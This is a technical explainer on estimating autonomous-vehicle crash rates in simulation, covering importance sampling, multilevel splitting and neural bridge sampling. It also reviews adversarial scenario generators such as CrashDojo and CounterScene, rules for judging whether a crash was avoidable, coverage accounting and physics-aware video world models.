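The error in an estimated crash rate depends almost entirely on the number of crashes observed, and an error of 10% requires about 100 crashes. If the probability of a crash, p, is one in a million, observing that many takes about 100 million runs. RoboWorld, the robot simulator described earlier, needed about 100 hours of computing for 4,186 runs of 30 seconds. At that speed, 100 million runs would take about 2.4 million hours.

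The same arithmetic applies to road testing. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, concluded that automated cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. If a car causes λ fatalities per mile, the chance of driving M miles without one is e^(−λM). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than λ, that chance must fall to 5%, which gives M = ln(20)/λ. For 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, roughly the US average, this requires 275 million miles without a fatality, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes from the report. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. A single fatality would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

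### Making crashes common and correcting for it

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the simulator than on the road, then corrects the result for the change. Let x stand for everything random in a run, such as the starting positions and manoeuvres of the other agents. Let P(x) be its probability in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered test, and let c(x) be 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the crash probability unchanged:

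p = Σₓ c(x)P(x) = Σₓ c(x)·[P(x)/q(x)]·q(x)

An engineer can therefore draw N scenarios from q, give each a weight w(x) = P(x)/q(x), and calculate

estimate of p = (1/N) Σᵢ c(xᵢ)w(xᵢ)

The estimate is right on average as long as q gives some probability to every scenario that can end in a crash.

Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one of every 1,000 runs, one in 1,000 of these cut-ins causes a crash, and nothing else causes crashes. The true crash probability is then one in a million per run. An engineer changes the simulator so that the cut-in happens in half of 200,000 runs.

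| Scenario | Natural probability | Probability in the test | Weight | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cut-in | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 100 |
| No sharp cut-in | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 0 |

If 200,000 runs produce 100 crashes, each with a weight of 0.002, the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.002/200,000, or one in a million. The error is about 10%, and plain simulation would need 500 times as many runs to be as accurate.

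The ideal q would contain only crashes, each in proportion to its natural probability. Every weight would then equal p, so a single run would give p exactly. But as O'Kelly and colleagues point out, building that q requires knowing p in advance.

### Unstable weights

The estimate can be badly wrong when q makes some crashes rarer. Suppose that one in ten million runs without a cut-in ends in a crash, which raises the true probability to 1.1 in a million. The test above has only about a 1% chance of including such a crash, and without one its estimate is about 9% too low. If one does occur, its weight of 1.998 makes the estimate ten times the true probability.

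Weights also multiply across the many choices in a run. If a car chooses between two manoeuvres with equal probability, and the test changes the odds to 60% and 40%, each choice has a weight of 0.83 or 1.25. The effective number of runs is roughly the actual number divided by the average squared weight, which is 1.04 for one choice, about 5 for 40 choices, and about 3,500 for the 200 choices that five cars make in 40 steps. If those 200 choices are unrelated to crashes, 100,000 runs are equivalent to only about 28.

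Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) show in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* that the variance of the crash-rate estimate can grow exponentially with the number of altered choices. They therefore alter only the few choices that matter and leave the rest natural.

### Adaptive and multilevel methods

Engineers often don't know which situations to make more common. The cross-entropy method finds them by running a batch of scenarios, picking out the most dangerous ones, such as the worst 1%, and shifting the sampling distribution towards them before the next batch.

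O'Kelly and colleagues used the method on a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California, with the ego vehicle and five other cars. A game engine drew the camera images, so they could test a vision-based policy as well as a mainly lidar-based one. They counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The method could alter the other cars' starting positions and speeds, and 404 parameters of the neural network that drove them. The resulting scenarios boxed in the ego vehicle, and the cars behind it were about 20% faster.

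The altered traffic produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. For an event with a probability of about 1 in 100,000, it reduced the standard error from 100,000 runs from 14.1 to 8.9 per million, as much as running 2.5 times as many plain simulations would. But this comparison leaves out the 100 rounds of 5,000 runs used to learn the sampling distribution. The vision-based policy needed only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs.

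The results for the vision-based policy also show signs of unstable weights. When the danger threshold rose from 0.24 to 0.25 seconds, the standard error more than quadrupled and exceeded that of plain simulation. A few heavily weighted runs would explain the jump.

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a chain of less rare ones. An engineer might first find runs in which the cars come within 5 metres, then use variations of those to find runs within 3 metres, and so on until they touch. The crash probability is the product of the probabilities of passing from each level to the next, so if one run in ten passes each of six levels, the crash probability is one in a million. If the runs at each level were independent, 5,400 per level, or 32,400 in total, would be enough for a 10% error. Real methods need more because some runs start as variations of others and so are not independent.

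Splitting also needs a measure of danger that rises gradually. If a child runs out from behind a van, the distance between car and child may give little warning until the last moment, so intermediate levels help less.

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the hard levels with a gradual tilt. If f(x) measures how safe a run is and γ is the threshold for failure, stage k draws scenarios in proportion to

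P(x)·exp(−βₖ·max(0, f(x) − γ))

The first stage, β = 0, is ordinary traffic. As β rises, safe scenarios become rarer. The method follows the gradient of f towards danger and estimates the ratio between neighbouring stages from their overlap. A neural network transforms the scenarios to increase that overlap.

They tested the method on a simple car-on-a-hill task, two rocket designs landing in gusty wind, and two policies that drive in a racing game from images. Every method had the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 runs. The table gives typical relative errors over ten trials, calculated as the square roots of the published mean squared errors. For the racing policies, the figures include only the random part of the error.

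| System | Approximate failure rate | Plain simulation | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 16 per million | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 23 per million | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 240 per million | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | 25 per million | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| WorldModelRacer | 9.5 per million | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Plain simulation would have needed between about 2.5 and 110 times as many runs to match neural bridge sampling. Multilevel splitting did worse than plain simulation on the hill task, where the dangerous scenarios form an irregular region that is hard to explore. The controller in that task had been formally proven to succeed when starting from rest, and it failed only when tiny variations were added to the starting speed.

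The two racing policies had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but one failed catastrophically about 2.6 times as often as the other. Average performance is therefore a poor guide to rare failures. However, errors of 35% to 48% are large for a precise comparison.

### Dangerous manoeuvres in natural traffic

In 2021, Feng and colleagues applied importance sampling to continuous highway driving. They first built a simulation of natural driving from recordings of drivers in Michigan. Once per second, the simulation selects one of 33 manoeuvres (two lane changes and 31 levels of acceleration) for each background vehicle, with the frequencies found in the recordings.

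In the adversarial version, the simulator scores every possible manoeuvre u of every nearby vehicle:

V(u) = natural probability of u × probability that u leads to a crash with the ego vehicle

The policy under test is a black box, so the second factor comes from simpler driving models that stand in for it. The simulator adds up the scores for each vehicle and selects the vehicle with the highest total, C. That vehicle then draws its next manoeuvre from

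q(u) = εP(u) + (1 − ε)V(u)/C

while all the others continue to behave naturally. The constant ε keeps some natural behaviour in the mix in case the scores are wrong. It also ensures that no single altered choice has a weight above 1/ε. If ε is 0.5 and the only threatening manoeuvre is a cut-in with a natural probability of 0.001, the weights are almost the same as in the table of cut-ins above.

Sharp cut-ins and two cars moving into the same lane became much more frequent, while hard braking by the car ahead stayed about as common. The simulator altered only five to seven of the more than 350 manoeuvres per mile near the ego vehicle. To correct the crash count, it multiplies together the weights P(u)/q(u) of the altered choices in each run.

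The researchers tested two policies on 400-metre drives. For a rule-based policy, the number of runs needed to reach a set precision fell from 44 million to 87,000, a speed-up of about 500 times. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, it fell from 141 million to 23,000, a speed-up of about 6,000 times. The second policy crashed in 4.6% of the altered runs, which corresponded after weighting to about 1.6 crashes per ten million runs in the natural environment. Plain simulation in that environment gave the same overall rate, and the rates for five types of collision also agreed within the precision of the test.

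Longer drives are harder because they contain more altered choices: a 25-kilometre drive would have around 100, compared with one or two in a 400-metre drive. With ε = 0.5, each could double the weight of the run. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to decide how often the selected vehicle should act dangerously at each moment. They removed moments with no bearing on a crash, more than 99% of the total, from the training data. The method needed about 1,800 runs instead of 1.7 million on 25-kilometre drives, and 3,760 instead of 8.9 million at a simulated German roundabout.

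The 2023 study also found that such a method underestimated the crash rate when the network learned only from traffic it had generated itself. If a sampler never generates a manoeuvre, its training data can't show that the manoeuvre causes crashes, and training can even reward the sampler for avoiding crashes that are difficult to measure. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed sampler.

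They then drove a real car, running the open-source driving software Autoware, among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. The estimates reached the required precision after 156 and 117 runs, while plain testing would have needed more than 20 million. But even the accelerated method would have taken around 10,000 runs with the full traffic models, so they used simplified ones. The crash rates therefore demonstrate the method but are weak evidence of the car's safety in real traffic.

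### TeraSim and percentile control

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to pedestrians, cyclists and roadworks. It defines each hazard by a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For instance, a driver who comes within 20 metres of a car moving at least 5 metres per second slower might fail to brake. *TeraSim* sets the probabilities from real crash statistics, then makes the hazards more common during the test and corrects for the change.

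In about 6,000 runs, Autoware's planner had 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, over 2,000 times the rate of the average human driver. The planner received the true positions of all agents, so perception errors did not cause any of these crashes. The paper gives no confidence interval for this rate and does not compare it with the rate in ordinary simulation. That comparison would have taken fairly little computation, because at 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, the planner would crash about 100 times in 24,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic.

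A different difficulty is saying how unusual a dangerous scenario is. In *How corner is a corner case?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measure danger by how closely in time two vehicles occupy the same patch of road. A gap of one second may be normal in dense traffic and extreme on an emptier road. Their model therefore learns, from the highway recordings in the highD dataset, how the smallest gap over the next seven seconds varies, given the last second of traffic. If F is the learned probability that the gap is no larger than a given value, a request for percentile s sets the target gap at

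F⁻¹(1 − s)

A diffusion model generates the vehicles' paths. A request for the 90th percentile should produce a scenario more dangerous than 90% of the natural futures from the same start. Of 1,440 requests, 1,422 produced scenarios within five percentile points of the target.

In principle, percentiles could supply weights for importance sampling. If a test drew the most dangerous 1% of futures half of the time, each would have a weight of 0.02. But a tolerance of five points is far too coarse for a one-in-a-million event (percentile 99.9999). The score also depends on the learned distribution, so a generated future can match the requested percentile even if that distribution doesn't match real traffic. Because the model also generates the ego vehicle's path, the percentile describes natural driving rather than what would happen with the policy under test.

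### Sampling error and model error

A crash rate estimated in simulation can be wrong because of sampling error, which comes from using a limited number of runs, or model error, which comes from wrong probabilities or outcomes in the simulator. Adding runs reduces only the sampling error.

Suppose a learned traffic model gives a dangerous manoeuvre a tenth of its true probability, and this manoeuvre causes all crashes. Importance sampling can make the manoeuvre as common in simulation as the engineer likes, but the weights that correct for this oversampling use the model's probability instead of the true one. If the real crash rate is one in a million, the estimate will therefore settle at one in ten million. More runs will shrink the error bar, which makes the estimate look more certain, but they won't correct it.

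The adversarial and natural environments use the same traffic model, so their agreement does not show that the model is accurate. Feng and colleagues checked the model by comparing speeds and gaps between cars in about 20,000 kilometres of simulation with those in the recordings. Their safer policy crashed about once every 2.5 million kilometres, so this check mostly covers ordinary driving. The recordings contained about 14,000 lane changes. If one lane change in 100,000 is dangerous enough to matter, there is an 87% chance that the recordings contain no such lane change.

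Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between simulated and real conditions could make engineers overconfident, and suggest looking for the highest failure rate over a range of plausible traffic models. Engineers can do a simpler check if they save the manoeuvres and weights from every run. To estimate the failure rate if a cut-in were ten times as common, they can multiply the weights of the runs that contain it by ten and reduce the others slightly so that the probabilities still add up to one. This needs no new simulation, but it can't account for manoeuvres that have zero probability in the model.

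Wrong simulated outcomes, such as the false collisions discussed earlier, also bias the estimated crash rate. A sampler that searches for crashes will concentrate on false ones if they are easier to find than real ones.

Model error matters less when engineers only want to find weaknesses. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that their method can still identify dangerous scenarios efficiently when the traffic model is inaccurate. Engineers can then examine each scenario without relying on the estimated crash rate.

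### Why video models are harder to sample

Importance sampling requires the ratio P(x)/q(x), but a video model usually provides no probability for a scenario such as "the van pulls out". A model that generates discrete tokens assigns a probability to each video, but only as one exact sequence, including every cloud and shadow. The probability that the van pulls out is the sum over all the videos in which it does, and there are far too many of these to list.

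A diffusion or flow-matching model starts from random noise with a known distribution, so engineers could alter the noise and calculate the weights exactly. This is difficult because there are so many noise values. GAIA-2, the driving model described at the start, represents 24 frames with about 81,000 numbers, each of which starts as noise. Shifting the average of each noise value by 0.01 standard deviations would reduce the effective number of runs by a factor of about 3,300, and a shift of 0.02 would reduce it by a factor of more than 100 trillion. Changing the noise in only a few directions would reduce it much less, but engineers would have to find the directions that make the van pull out.

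Text prompts and other forms of steering don't solve the problem of estimating crash rates. *StressDream* (2026) steers driving and robot video models towards failures described in words, and it detects many more possible failures than ordinary generation does. Its results show that the model can generate a failure after a given series of actions, but they don't measure how often that failure would happen.

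Other recent work samples something simpler than video. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) generates sequences of errors in what a car observes and checks whether the resulting crashes resemble the true range of failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) applies importance sampling to a policy that fails about once in 2,800 runs on the four-legged robot Go2. It assigns importance weights to the robot's states and multiplies them over the steps of a run.

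*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 91 studies and found that most used generative AI to create, alter or interpret test scenarios. No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used importance sampling or multilevel splitting to estimate a crash rate in a world model that generates video.

The most practical approach may be to calculate the probabilities with a separate traffic simulator. In systems such as OmniDreams, the video model generates only the appearance of other agents, and their paths come from outside it. Engineers could make dangerous paths more common, use the traffic simulator to calculate the weights that correct for this, and let the policy drive from the generated images, much as O'Kelly's team did with a game engine. They could first check the method against plain simulation on a failure that happens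 about once in 1,000 runs, since plain simulation needs only about 100,000 runs to estimate that rate with a 10% relative error.

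## Generating dangerous scenarios and deciding which count as evidence

A single crash shows that a policy can fail, but not how often. Guided scenario generators steer simulated traffic towards a collision without recording how unlikely the result is, so a policy that crashes in 30 of 100 generated scenes could have almost any crash rate on the road. Those crashes are still useful if they reveal weaknesses that engineers can fix, which depends on whether the other road users behaved as people might and whether a better policy would have avoided the crash.

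### How guidance produces a collision

Most of these generators steer a learned traffic model, a world model that predicts vehicles' paths on a map rather than video frames. Like the video models, many traffic models start from random noise and remove it in steps, but they produce a series of accelerations and turns. An engineer chooses one vehicle as the attacker and defines a score that falls as the attacker gets closer to the ego vehicle. During denoising, an optimiser adjusts the attacker's planned actions to lower that score.

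Jing, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CrashDojo*, do this with a flow-matching model. Let z(s) be the partly denoised actions at stage s, which runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished). Let z* be the optimiser's improved version of the finished actions that the model currently predicts. The next step is

z(s + h) = z(s) + h·(z* − z(s))/(1 − s)

The optimiser can search only within a fixed distance of the model's prediction, which limits how far the attacker can depart from the driving the model learned.

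If a generator favours collisions too strongly, the attacking vehicle stops behaving as if a real driver were in control. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared crashes from two earlier generators, STRIVE and LD-scene, with reconstructions of real ones. Vehicles in the real crashes slowed more and more as the impact approached, while those in the generated crashes mostly kept accelerating.

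Other faults appear when one objective function covers both the attacker and the ego vehicle's response. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the term meant to keep the ego vehicle safe can push the attacker away and cancel the attack. The attacker can also act to provoke the ego vehicle's response. In one cut-in on a US highway, the attacker pulled in front and braked to a standstill.

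Their method plans the attack against an ego vehicle that does not react, fixes the attacker's path, and then searches for a safe response. The response cannot begin until the attack is under way and a reaction delay has passed. In the same cut-in, the ego vehicle only had to brake at 2.8 metres per second squared under this method, so a policy that crashed there would have made an avoidable mistake.

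### Avoidable and unavoidable crashes

Testers need a rule for deciding whether a policy could have avoided a crash. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a crash as avoidable if, at any instant in the last two seconds, the ego vehicle had at least 5 metres of space to move sideways or a clear distance ahead greater than its stopping distance. At v metres per second, the rule sets the stopping distance in metres at

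v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5

where 6.5 is the assumed maximum braking in metres per second squared and 1.5 is a safety margin. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), this gives 18.8 metres. The rule allows no reaction time, and a delay of one second would add another 15 metres. As written, it also counts a crash as avoidable if the road was clear two seconds before impact, even if another car cut in only one second before. *Teach-to-Crash* treats the result as weak evidence of a correctable fault.

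Measuring from the moment the hazard appears fixes that problem but can favour fast driving. Suppose a car pulls out and stops 25 metres ahead. By the same formula, a policy driving at 15 metres per second could have stopped in time, so a crash counts against it. At 20 metres per second the stopping distance is 32.3 metres, so a crash counts as unavoidable and is excluded from the results, even though driving more slowly would have prevented it.

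A different approach compares the policy with a model of a careful and competent human driver, a standard from a United Nations regulation on automated driving. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents CARS, a generator that aims for crashes such a driver would have avoided. In scenes from the nuScenes dataset, the main driver model could avoid 88.7% of the crashes CARS generated, and two alternative models could avoid 79.7% and 97.1%. All three could avoid 73.8% of the crashes and none could avoid 2.2%, so for the remaining 24%, whether a crash counted as avoidable depended on the choice of driver model.

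The best rival generator reached about half of CARS's main result, though it was not built to pass this test. CARS's share fell to 57.5% at German roundabouts. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because a reference driver who responds by braking has fewer ways to escape a conflict on a curve.

Testers can also have another policy attempt the scenario. *SaFeR*, a scenario generator unrelated to the similarly named training method described earlier, first counts collisions while the ego vehicle follows its recorded path, then has a reactive planner drive the same scenarios. ADV-BMT, the generator that caused the most collisions in the first stage, did disproportionately badly in the second. *SaFeR* concludes that most of ADV-BMT's crashes were unavoidable, but that inference is too strong because a better planner might have avoided them.

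### CrashDojo's fixed requests

CrashDojo chooses the attacker's behaviour before the run begins. It lists possible combinations of vehicle, manoeuvre and settings, using a US government classification of pre-crash situations. The manoeuvres are braking ahead of the ego vehicle, cutting in, drifting partly into its lane, crossing its path and merging. The road layout limits the choice, since a cut-in requires a vehicle in a neighbouring lane.

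Each candidate then goes through seven checks:

- the traffic situation;
- the road structure;
- support in accident records, where the crash type must make up at least 0.5% of recorded crashes on that kind of road;
- the vehicle's size and recent motion;
- whether the manoeuvre would hit the ego vehicle or come within 2 metres of it on its recorded path;
- the intensity of the manoeuvre;
- whether the request is complete.

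The system picks the candidate with the fewest failed checks and breaks ties by choosing the one with the fewest checks that had insufficient evidence. If candidates are still tied, it compares the strength of the accident evidence and how close the vehicles would come, so a near-certain collision cannot make up for a failed check. The chosen candidate may still have failed checks if every candidate failed at least one.

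The chosen request stays fixed for the whole run. In one example, a car must start moving sideways after 1.4 seconds, shift 2.8 metres over the next 3.5 seconds, and speed up from 2.4 to 4.4 metres per second.

Every half second, the system observes what the ego vehicle has done and replans the attacker's motion. If the ego vehicle brakes, the attacker's path can change, but the timing of the lane change stays fixed. The system steers the attacker towards contact more strongly when the vehicles are far from colliding than when they are close.

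Before each half-second of motion, the system checks up to five candidate paths against physical limits. Speed must stay below 25 metres per second, braking below 6 metres per second squared, and sideways acceleration below 4 metres per second squared. It also checks for jerky motion, leaving the road and hitting bystanders. If no path passes, the system uses the one with the smallest violations, and the run still counts in the results.

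Jing and colleagues compared CrashDojo with SAFE-SIM, a 2024 method that steers a diffusion traffic model towards chosen types of collision. They used 100 scenes from nuScenes and 100 from nuPlan, with two learned planners and three rule-based ones. Each cell gives the CrashDojo figure first and the SAFE-SIM figure second. The last column is the average share of time the attacker spent partly off the road.

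| Scenes and planners | Ego vehicle and attacker collide | Ego vehicle collides with any vehicle | Attacker hits another vehicle | Attacker off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, learned | 34.5% / 34.5% | 57.5% / 55.5% | 10.5% / 20.0% | 1.1% / 4.0% |
| nuPlan, rule-based | 9.7% / 9.7% | 59.0% / 54.3% | 18.7% / 26.0% | 1.8% / 5.2% |
| nuScenes, learned | 20.5% / 11.5% | 32.5% / 23.0% | 12.0% / 16.0% | 23.7% / 30.5% |
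| nuScenes, rule-based | 7.3% / 8.0% | 22.3% / 19.3% | 14.0% / 14.7% | 24.1% / 31.1% |

CrashDojo's main advantage is a better-behaved attacker. CrashDojo caused clearly more collisions with the attacker in only one of the four groups, and the comparison used a single random seed.

The second column of results needs particular caution. With rule-based planners on nuPlan, the ego vehicle collided with something in 177 of 300 CrashDojo runs, but with the chosen attacker in only 29. In the other 148, it hit only vehicles that were replaying their recorded paths and could not brake for it, so many of those collisions may be faults of the simulation. With one planner, PDM-Closed, the ego vehicle collided with something in 52 runs, but with the attacker in only 1.

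The tests also covered few kinds of dangerous scenario. Of the 200 requests, 164 changed only the attacker's speed, for example by having a car ahead brake, and none involved a merge. The evaluation did not measure how many of the crashes were avoidable.

### Crash records, critical agents and camera video

Peng and colleagues' CrashSim generator copies how individual real crashes unfolded. A vision-language model uses crash statistics to identify a plausible conflict in an ordinary traffic scene. The system then retrieves a similar crash from a small library and transfers its timing and relative motion to the scene. Emergency responses made up 32% of the pre-crash sequence in real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's crashes and 12% in those it generated without the library.

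Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to build a dataset of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes. On a normalised scale, the gap between the best and worst of five planners was 0.08 in ordinary nuScenes traffic and 0.58 on the new dataset. The wider gap makes the planners easier to tell apart, but it doesn't show that they would rank in the same order on real roads.

Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, look for the vehicle whose behaviour is keeping the scene safe, such as a driver who yields at a junction. Where two paths cross, their danger score is

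relative speed / (difference in arrival times + 0.5)

Guidance then steers that vehicle into the crossing area and reduces the difference in arrival times. In the longest runs, which lasted 8 to 10 seconds, CounterScene produced collisions in 22.7% of cases, compared with 15.3% for STRIVE and 12.3% for another generator, CCDiff. CounterScene's vehicles also stayed closer to their recorded paths. For every method, the researchers generated 16 versions of each scene and kept the most dangerous, which is another reason not to read these figures as crash rates.

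When they changed only how the attacker was chosen, the collision rate was 11.0% with their method and 10.0% with a random choice. The vehicles strayed 0.72 metres on average with their method and 1.02 metres with a random choice, so the choice of attacker affected how natural the motion was more than how many crashes occurred. Choosing the vehicle with the shortest time to collision gave a collision rate of 8.0%, lower than a random choice. In a separate experiment in *CrashDojo*, the same rule did no worse than a random choice, so the result may depend on the rest of the system.

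These generators produce only paths, so they cannot test a policy that drives from camera images. In *Challenger*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) plan an attacker's path and then use a video model to render the scene from six cameras. They tested four policies on 156 such scenes. The share of the policy's planned paths that led to a collision rose from 0.29% on the original footage to 3.95% on these scenes for UniAD, and from 0.26% to 7.05% for VAD. On ordinary scenes rendered by the same video model, no policy exceeded 0.37%, so the rendering explains little of the increase.

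Challenger discards any scene in which the ego vehicle could not safely follow its recorded path. This guarantees that every scenario has a solution, but it also removes every scenario in which the car has to brake or swerve to avoid a crash. The tests are also open loop, so the attacker never responds to the policy. *Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a closed-loop alternative with 300 scenarios in eight categories. It inserts generated 3D objects into reconstructed streets and uses a video model to repair the rendering faults.

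### Requested, realised and valid coverage

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose a way to account for generated tests, whichever system produces them. Testers first divide what they want to cover into categories, such as combinations of weather, manoeuvre and risk. Let R be the set of categories they request, A the set that actually occurs in the runs, and V the set backed by at least one plausible run that is not a duplicate. Then

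realised coverage = |A ∩ R| / |R|

valid coverage = |V ∩ R| / |R|

Suppose testers request 20 scenario categories. If 15 occur and 9 have valid evidence, realised coverage is 75% and valid coverage is 45%. A request for a pedestrian crossing the road on a rainy night does not count as realised if the run shows only cars in daylight.

A ledger labels each valid run as safe, dangerous or a failure of the policy. Failures that repeat a known pattern are duplicates and together count once. Artefacts come from faults in the generator, the map or the simulated physics, and do not count. In 1,219 events from the TeraSim simulator, Cui and colleagues labelled 230 as valid failures, 299 as valid dangerous situations and 690 as artefacts, such as emergency stops where the map has a broken road connection.

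Testing can stop when recent runs have added almost no valid coverage or new kinds of failure, and the uncertainty interval around the estimated failure probability is narrow. Artefacts must also be below a set share, and no required category can be empty. The testers choose all these thresholds. In one trial on an artificial pool of runs, the rule ended testing after 66 runs. Sixty-six random runs have only about an even chance of including a failure that occurs once in 100 runs, so a rule that stops this early will miss many rare failures.

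Cui and colleagues also applied the accounting to DriveArena, which combines a traffic simulator with WorldDreamer, a model that generates the camera images. They requested 360 runs, split evenly across UniAD and VAD, two durations and six descriptions of the conditions.

| Policy and duration | Requested | Fully realised | Partly realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, 5 seconds | 90 | 84 | 6 |
| UniAD, 7.5 seconds | 90 | 58 | 32 |
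| VAD, 5 seconds | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| VAD, 7.5 seconds | 90 | 72 | 18 |
| Total | 360 | 304 | 56 |

Here, "fully realised" means that the system produced a complete closed-loop record, whether or not the images showed the requested rain or the policy failed. In the 7.5-second runs under the default cloudy conditions, UniAD never responded, so those runs provide no evidence of how safely it drives. Dropping the partial runs would remove 38 of UniAD's 180 requests but only 18 of VAD's, so the two policies would no longer be compared under the same conditions.

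### From ten crashes to three

Suppose engineers ask for cut-ins and the generator returns ten crashes. The table applies the ledger together with a test of avoidability.

| Reason for removal | Crashes removed | Crashes left |
|---|---|---|
| The other car never cut in | 2 | 8 |
| The other car jumped sideways between two frames | 2 | 6 |
| The other car cut in too late for any response | 1 | 5 |
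| The crash repeats one already on the list | 2 | 3 |

*WM-Cov* defines precision as the number of valid failures divided by the total number of valid failures, artefacts, invalid runs and unmet requests. Here that is 3/(3 + 5), or 37.5%.

Three is the right count for a list of weaknesses to fix, but not for estimating a crash rate. That estimate needs the repeated crashes, which are evidence of how often a failure happens, and the probability weights discussed earlier. The two crashes without a cut-in may also be real failures. The ledger excludes them because they don't fit this request, but engineers should still look at them.

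### Who decides what is valid

Cui and colleagues checked their labels on 141 cases using a written set of rules, and reviewed the disagreements themselves. The labels matched exactly in only 41% of cases, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.28. The two sets agreed completely on which cases were artefacts, and most disputes were about duplicates. In the example above, a stricter definition of a duplicate could turn three distinct failures into five. The agreement on artefacts is reassuring, but nobody outside the team took part in the check.

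CrashDojo used a weaker check, in which a vision-language model examined 48 clips for jumps, changes of identity and missing vehicles. It accepted every clip. The model detected an artificial jump of 11.9 metres, but software had already given the model the vehicle's largest movement between frames. There are no human labels to compare with the model's judgements.

Filters can also remove events that are strange but real. CrashDojo's braking limit, 6 metres per second squared, is below the 6.5 that *Teach-to-Crash* assumes and below what a modern car can achieve on a dry road. A driver ahead who brakes as hard as possible for a deer would therefore exceed the limit. The 0.5% threshold for accident records can exclude the rarest kinds of crash, which engineers are least likely to have planned for.

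Testers could measure this loss by running their filters on recordings of real crashes and counting how many the filters reject. Neither *CrashDojo* nor *WM-Cov* reports such a test, although the fine-tuned plausibility judges described earlier show how large the loss can be. WM-Cov's ledger keeps a reason with each label, so an independent reviewer could check a random sample of the rejected crashes for any that were wrongly rejected.

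## Adding 3D geometry, occupancy and physics engines

Filters remove impossible crashes after a model has generated them. Developers can also try to prevent these errors by giving the model explicit data on positions or motion, which it would otherwise have to infer from pixels.

| Design | What it fixes | What the learned part still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on boxes, maps or depth | Where the roads and agents ought to be | Whether the video follows the input, and anything that has no box |
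| Predicting occupancy, then rendering | One 3D layout for all cameras at each step | How the layout changes and what it looks like |
| Keeping a persistent 3D scene | A stored place for objects, even hidden ones | How they move, unless an engine moves them |
| Moving objects with a physics engine, then rendering | Motion that follows from the chosen masses, friction and contact rules | Appearance, and whether the picture matches the motion |

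### Conditioning on boxes, maps and depth

*CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical generator of this kind, DriveSora. Its video model receives each agent's box through attention, as coordinates, a heading, an identity number and a short description. It receives the road map as a picture of coloured lines, through an added branch of the network.

During training, the developers drop each input from 5% of the examples, so the model learns to predict with and without it. During generation, they exaggerate the difference that the boxes make:

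guided prediction = prediction without boxes + λ × (prediction with boxes − prediction without boxes)

A larger λ gives the boxes more influence, but no value forces the video to obey them.

The layout can come from a conventional simulator. *Physical Informed Driving World Model* (2024) used boxes and lane lines from CARLA to generate sudden braking and cut-ins. If the source motion is implausible, the video will be too. For example, if a planner sends the ego vehicle through a guardrail, a generator that follows the path has to draw an impossible event, and the vehicles in the video often melt or pass through each other.

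### Correcting impossible paths

*Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents PhyGenesis, which corrects vehicles' paths before it generates video. The corrector is a learned network, not a physics engine. It takes the 2D paths of all vehicles, the starting camera images and the map, and returns each vehicle's position, height and rotation over time.

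The network trains on crashes simulated in CARLA. The researchers keep each vehicle's path up to the impact, then extend it at the speed the vehicle had before the crash, so that it passes through whatever it hit. The network learns to turn these altered paths back into the ones CARLA computed. The video generator trains separately on correct paths, using 9.7 hours of CARLA clips with collisions and other extreme events and 4.6 hours of ordinary driving from nuScenes.

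The researchers removed one part at a time and tested each resulting version on impossible paths. They used two sets of clips, one in which the ego vehicle drives dangerously and one in which a nearby vehicle does. A vision-language model assigns the physics score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Version | FVD, ego vehicle dangerous | Physics score | FVD, other vehicle dangerous | Physics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
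| Full PhyGenesis | 72.5 | 0.71 | 77.8 | 0.87 |
| No path correction | 116.5 | 0.65 | 89.3 | 0.85 |
| No CARLA clips for the video generator | 82.4 | 0.71 | 89.8 | 0.84 |

Both parts brought the video closer to the reference clips. When the generator received the true paths instead, its FVD was 57.0 on the first set and 59.4 on the second. Path correction therefore removed about three quarters of the FVD increase caused by impossible paths on the first set and less than two fifths on the second.

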